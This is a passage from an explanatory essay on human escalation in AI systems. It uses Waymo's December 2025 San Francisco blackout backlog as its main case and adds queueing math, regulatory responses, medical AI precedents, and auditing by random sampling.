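More escalations could lower accuracy even if each reviewer performed as well as before, because these studies usually had several people review each case. For the quotations, individual fact-checkers were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, and majority votes were right on 84.5%. If a surge in escalations left time for only one person per sentence, the whole system's accuracy would fall from 91.3% to about 90%, and its lead over the AI alone would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to about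 2.2. Tiredness, which Mou and colleagues observed in image annotators, would reduce accuracy further.

AI help doesn't necessarily save reviewers time. Shi and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller parts and having the AI fill in the parts where its confidence was high. In one case, reviewers took 57 to 347 seconds with this help and 27 to 80 seconds without it, and all three who had the help chose the wrong answer. Across the datasets, large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

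## Escalation in deployed systems

In deployment, a late answer can do as much harm as a wrong one. The experiments with human reviewers did not test this, because nothing got worse while a case waited. In the best-documented example, a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 led Waymo's driverless taxis to send requests for help faster than people could answer them.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

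A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker doesn't steer the car; according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer specific questions, and the car's software can use or reject their advice.

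Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo's later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) gives a timeline. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Because the cars wait for an answer, some stood at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back. The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed, but nightfall and evening traffic are possible reasons.

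Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure appears to count stops as cars. Some of the stops came from ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest match the city's count of at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve.

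At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The blackout had therefore also overloaded the queue for people trying to get the cars moved.

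### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how fast its staff cleared them, but an invented example shows the mechanism. A team that can answer 300 requests an hour receives 450. After two hours, 300 requests are waiting, so a new one waits an hour. In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ and the team clears them at a lower rate μ, the wait after t hours is

(λ − μ)t / μ

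The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 200 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes three hours to clear.

This formula suits posts or insurance claims, which keep arriving however long the queue is. A fleet's queue levels off because a waiting car sends no further requests. With 800 cars, arrivals drop from 450 to 300 an hour once about 267 cars are standing still, and a new request then waits 53 minutes. Stranded cars can also block other cars, which may then need help too.

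In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That allows an average of at most 84 seconds of attention per car each hour, which is plenty if few cars need help at the same time. This is a reasonable assumption on an ordinary day, when the problems cars encounter, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch, are unrelated.

Suppose 800 cars each independently have a 1% chance of sending a help request in any given minute. The average is 8 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so a team that can answer 17 a minute will almost never fall behind. If a blackout raises every car's chance to 5%, the average rises to 40. A fleet of 8,000 cars normally averages 80 requests a minute, and capacity for 107 gives about the same protection against chance variation, but the same blackout raises the average to 400. Staffing based on independent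 requests therefore leaves a large fleet more exposed to a common cause than a small one.

### Who or what was at fault

Experts quoted in an early Axios report, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, suspected instead that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks, so the cars couldn't reach the remote staff at all. More staff would not have solved that. But a total loss of contact seems inconsistent with Waymo's later figures, since nearly all the long stops ended without anyone going to the car. Patchy coverage could still have slowed the answers, though Waymo doesn't discuss this in its filing.

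Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. This is compatible with Waymo's account that a backlog kept the cars standing still, since Koopman's criticism is that the company let the backlog build up. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline partly supports him, because 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. In the example with 450 requests an hour, about 140 would pile up in that time. Suspending service when the first signals failed would have been harder to justify, because the cars coped for hours afterward. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

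In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised two further possibilities, that the cars rejected the advice they received or that the company managed its queue of help requests badly. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is first in the queue but stuck on the road behind car B, which is last in the queue, answering A first does not get it moving. Waymo later told city officials that it was creating a triage system, which suggests that the order in which it answered requests was at least part of the problem.

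### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out. Its director of product management told a city hearing that cars in such a region don't need to send requests about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example above, removing just a third of the requests stops the queue from growing.

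The alternative is to employ spare staff, who would have little to do on most days. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

Stopping cars from requesting human checks in one part of the city has the same effect as lowering their confidence threshold there. The number of added errors depends on how often a person's answer prevented a mistake, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. If the checks prevented one error per 1,000 requests, dropping 5,000 requests would let through 5 errors. If they prevented one per 50, it would let through 100. Waymo describes the checks as a precaution from its early deployment, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth, but outsiders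 can't verify this.

Some junctions with dark signals were not four-way stops during the blackout, because police were directing traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026, partly because of how they behaved at junctions that people were controlling manually. Nothing public connects that recall with the outage setting. But a car that proceeds through such a junction without asking a human could be wrong, and a setting shared by the whole fleet could cause many cars to make the same mistake at once.

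A company can also change what a car does when nobody answers its request for help. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for where an automated car may stop, because pausing in a traffic lane is not a safe default. If cars pulled over after a minute without an answer, an overloaded queue would lead to lost rides instead of blocked streets. This works only if the car can find somewhere to stop without help.

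### Regulators and the incidents of 2026

In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service after asking the company about its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission ruled the objection out of scope because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for safe operation on public roads, so the decision contains no finding about what went wrong.

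In April, the California DMV had adopted rules requiring companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Those rules address the caller left on hold and the blocked firefighters. The announcement also mentions training and licensing standards for remote staff, but not a minimum number of staff or a deadline for answering a car.

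Many of the later incidents involved cars that kept going when they should have stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children. Nobody was hit. Escalation made the outcome worse, since the car had already stopped correctly and a prompt but wrong answer set it moving again. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so here.

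Earlier school bus incidents had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but set off again while it was still signalling. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

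Construction zones were a more persistent problem. The Washington Times (2026) reported that cars drove into closed areas around Phoenix six times in April, and that seven cars did so near San Francisco on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists as one cause that a car may fail to recognise the construction zone. An unrecognised hazard doesn't trigger a request to remote staff, so adding more staff would not help. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, noting that earlier restrictions and corrections had not ended the incursions.

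NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May recall of cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, which was too weak a response to the warning they had. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports the opposite problem in November, when the company paused service in the city after cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

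### Two medical precedents

Medical systems had produced too many escalations well before the blackout. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) is a field study of a Google system in Thailand that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The system rejected poor-quality images to avoid unreliable diagnoses. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and in the first six months the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients whose images were rejected needed to see a specialist, which could mean a trip to another clinic on another day.

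The gate was working as designed, but its standard for a usable image did not suit the conditions in many clinics. It caught poor images but led to extra journeys and appointments. A later study at nine Thai clinics (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) found that the system detected about 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease. This is good evidence about its diagnoses, but it doesn't show how many patients a clinic will have to refer because of bad photographs.

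The other case is breast screening in Britain. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial AI system on three years of past mammograms. With the threshold set in advance, it would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, compared with about 5% in the actual service. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced this to 13%. A software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

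Because the study was retrospective, no woman was called back on the AI system's advice. In live use, a tripled recall rate would have been obvious within days. If the upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the clinic would have seen fewer recalls and might have welcomed the drop. Some of the missed cancers would have been found only when women developed symptoms before their next screening.

### Why overload is easier to find

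Public records have the same bias. When a car stops at a junction, passers-by film it, dispatchers log their calls, and California has an official measure for stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. A car that drives smoothly past a school bus produces no request and no stoppage, so it enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it.

Suppose a fleet has 500 harmful stalls and 500 harmful confident errors in a year, and outsiders report 80% of the stalls and 4% of the errors. The public record would then contain 400 stalls and 20 errors, making stalls look twenty times as common as errors when the two are equally common. The real reporting rates are unknown, so nobody can calculate the true numbers from the public cases.

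The school bus incidents are an informative exception because the buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally, regardless of the driving system's confidence. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asked whether such violations had been happening all along and had been missed or ignored until they became public. Most other kinds of driving error have no equivalent cameras.

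Even the evidence on overload is incomplete. Waymo at first treated its stoppage figures as confidential, but released them three weeks later. In a 2026 US Senate investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a fleet's coverage, let alone its selective risk.

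### Checking a random sample of accepted cases

People can find confident errors most directly by checking a random sample of accepted cases. In the first section's example of 1,000 cases before and after a shift, checking 50 accepted cases would very probably have exposed the rise in selective risk. The chance of finding five or more errors in a sample that size is 0.3% at a selective risk of 2%, but 98% at a selective risk of 20%.

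The sample also gives an estimate of how many errors the system missed. If the system accepts 10,000 cases a week and reviewers find 6 errors in a random 200, the estimated error rate is 3%, or about 300 missed errors a week. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 110 to 640, but complaints alone would not provide an estimate.

Ruling out rare errors takes far more checks than the 59 that ruled out a selective risk of 5% in the theory section. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the same confidence takes about 30,000 error-free checks. A robotaxi company could make this more manageable by checking risky situations more often. It might check one in ten encounters with a school bus and one in 1,000 other trips, then estimate the total by counting each error in the first group as 10 and each error in the second as 1,000. But if the software never recognised the bus, the trip would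 fall into the second group, so the company can't stop checking trips that seem ordinary.

Reviewers' own mistakes matter more when the system's errors are rare. If 1% of accepted cases are wrong and a reviewer also objects to 3% of the correct ones, most reported errors will be false alarms, so a second person should check each reported error. Reviewers should also judge each case before seeing the system's output, because it can easily mislead them.

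Reviewers can use recordings to check a sample of the decisions that driverless cars made with high confidence, so no car has to wait for the result. The same reviewers also answer urgent requests, and during a surge they may have to postpone the checks. The company then loses its only routine measure of confident errors when the cases are least familiar, so it needs to reserve some reviewers' time for the sample.
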